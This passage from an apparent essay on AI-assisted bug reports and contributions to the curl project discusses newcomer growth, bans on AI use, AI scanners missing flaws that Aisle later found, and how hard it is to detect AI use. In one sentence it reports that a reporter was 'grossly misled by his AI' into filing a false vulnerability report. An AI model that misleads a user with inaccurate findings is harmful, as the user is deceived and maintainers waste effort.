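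Here too, there is little evidence that AI reports have caused maintainers to leave. In October 2026 Daniel Gustafsson left curl's security team, and the maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, announced that they would stop work on it in April 2027. Stenberg mentioned both in his weekly e-mail of 16 October but did not connect either to AI reports.

### Newcomers, missed flaws and undetectable AI

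Strict restrictions on AI are most likely to hurt beginners, who have recently contributed a lot to curl. By 21 November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, its highest number ever. Fourteen people had each contributed at least ten changes that year, five of them newcomers. Stenberg attributes the influx partly to AI, which gives people help and confidence, and partly to the public vulnerability reports, which give them something to work on. A ban on AI-assisted patches would probably have turned some of these people away.

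In the survey, 71% of maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to start, but more respondents said that new contributors need extra mentoring than said they need less. Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing and commenting on other people's changes, which he thinks is worthwhile because it enlarges the team.

Bans can also affect people who meant well. In August curl received its first false AI report in months. Stenberg wrote in his weekly e-mail of 14 August 2026 that the reporter seemed to have been "grossly misled by his AI", and that curl had banned him. Stenberg mentions no earlier offence. Donaldson would block only persistent offenders, which is fairer, but most bad reports come from people who haven't sent enough of them to count as persistent.

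Valsorda assumes that if a project turns away a reporter, somebody else will soon find the same flaw, which would make the refusal matter less. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's security scanner could find nothing more in curl. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Aisle had submitted 29 reports a day later, and six of its findings became CVEs. Fort is writing for Aisle, which has a product to sell, but Stenberg's posts confirm the sequence of events. Two of the best-known tools had missed these flaws, so a project that had blocked Aisle could not have counted on either to report them.

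Rules aimed at AI are also hard to enforce because maintainers can't reliably identify its use. Stenberg says he can generally tell from a report's language and length, but a reporter can remove both clues by rewriting the text in three plain sentences. In the survey, about one in five contributors never mentioned their use of AI, and 26% of projects had no way of checking AI-assisted contributions. A ban therefore mainly affects people who reveal their use of AI, whether through carelessness or honesty. Even reliable detection wouldn't help with curl's security reports. If AI plays a part in all of them, a ban would have excluded the HIGH flaw along with the trivial ones.
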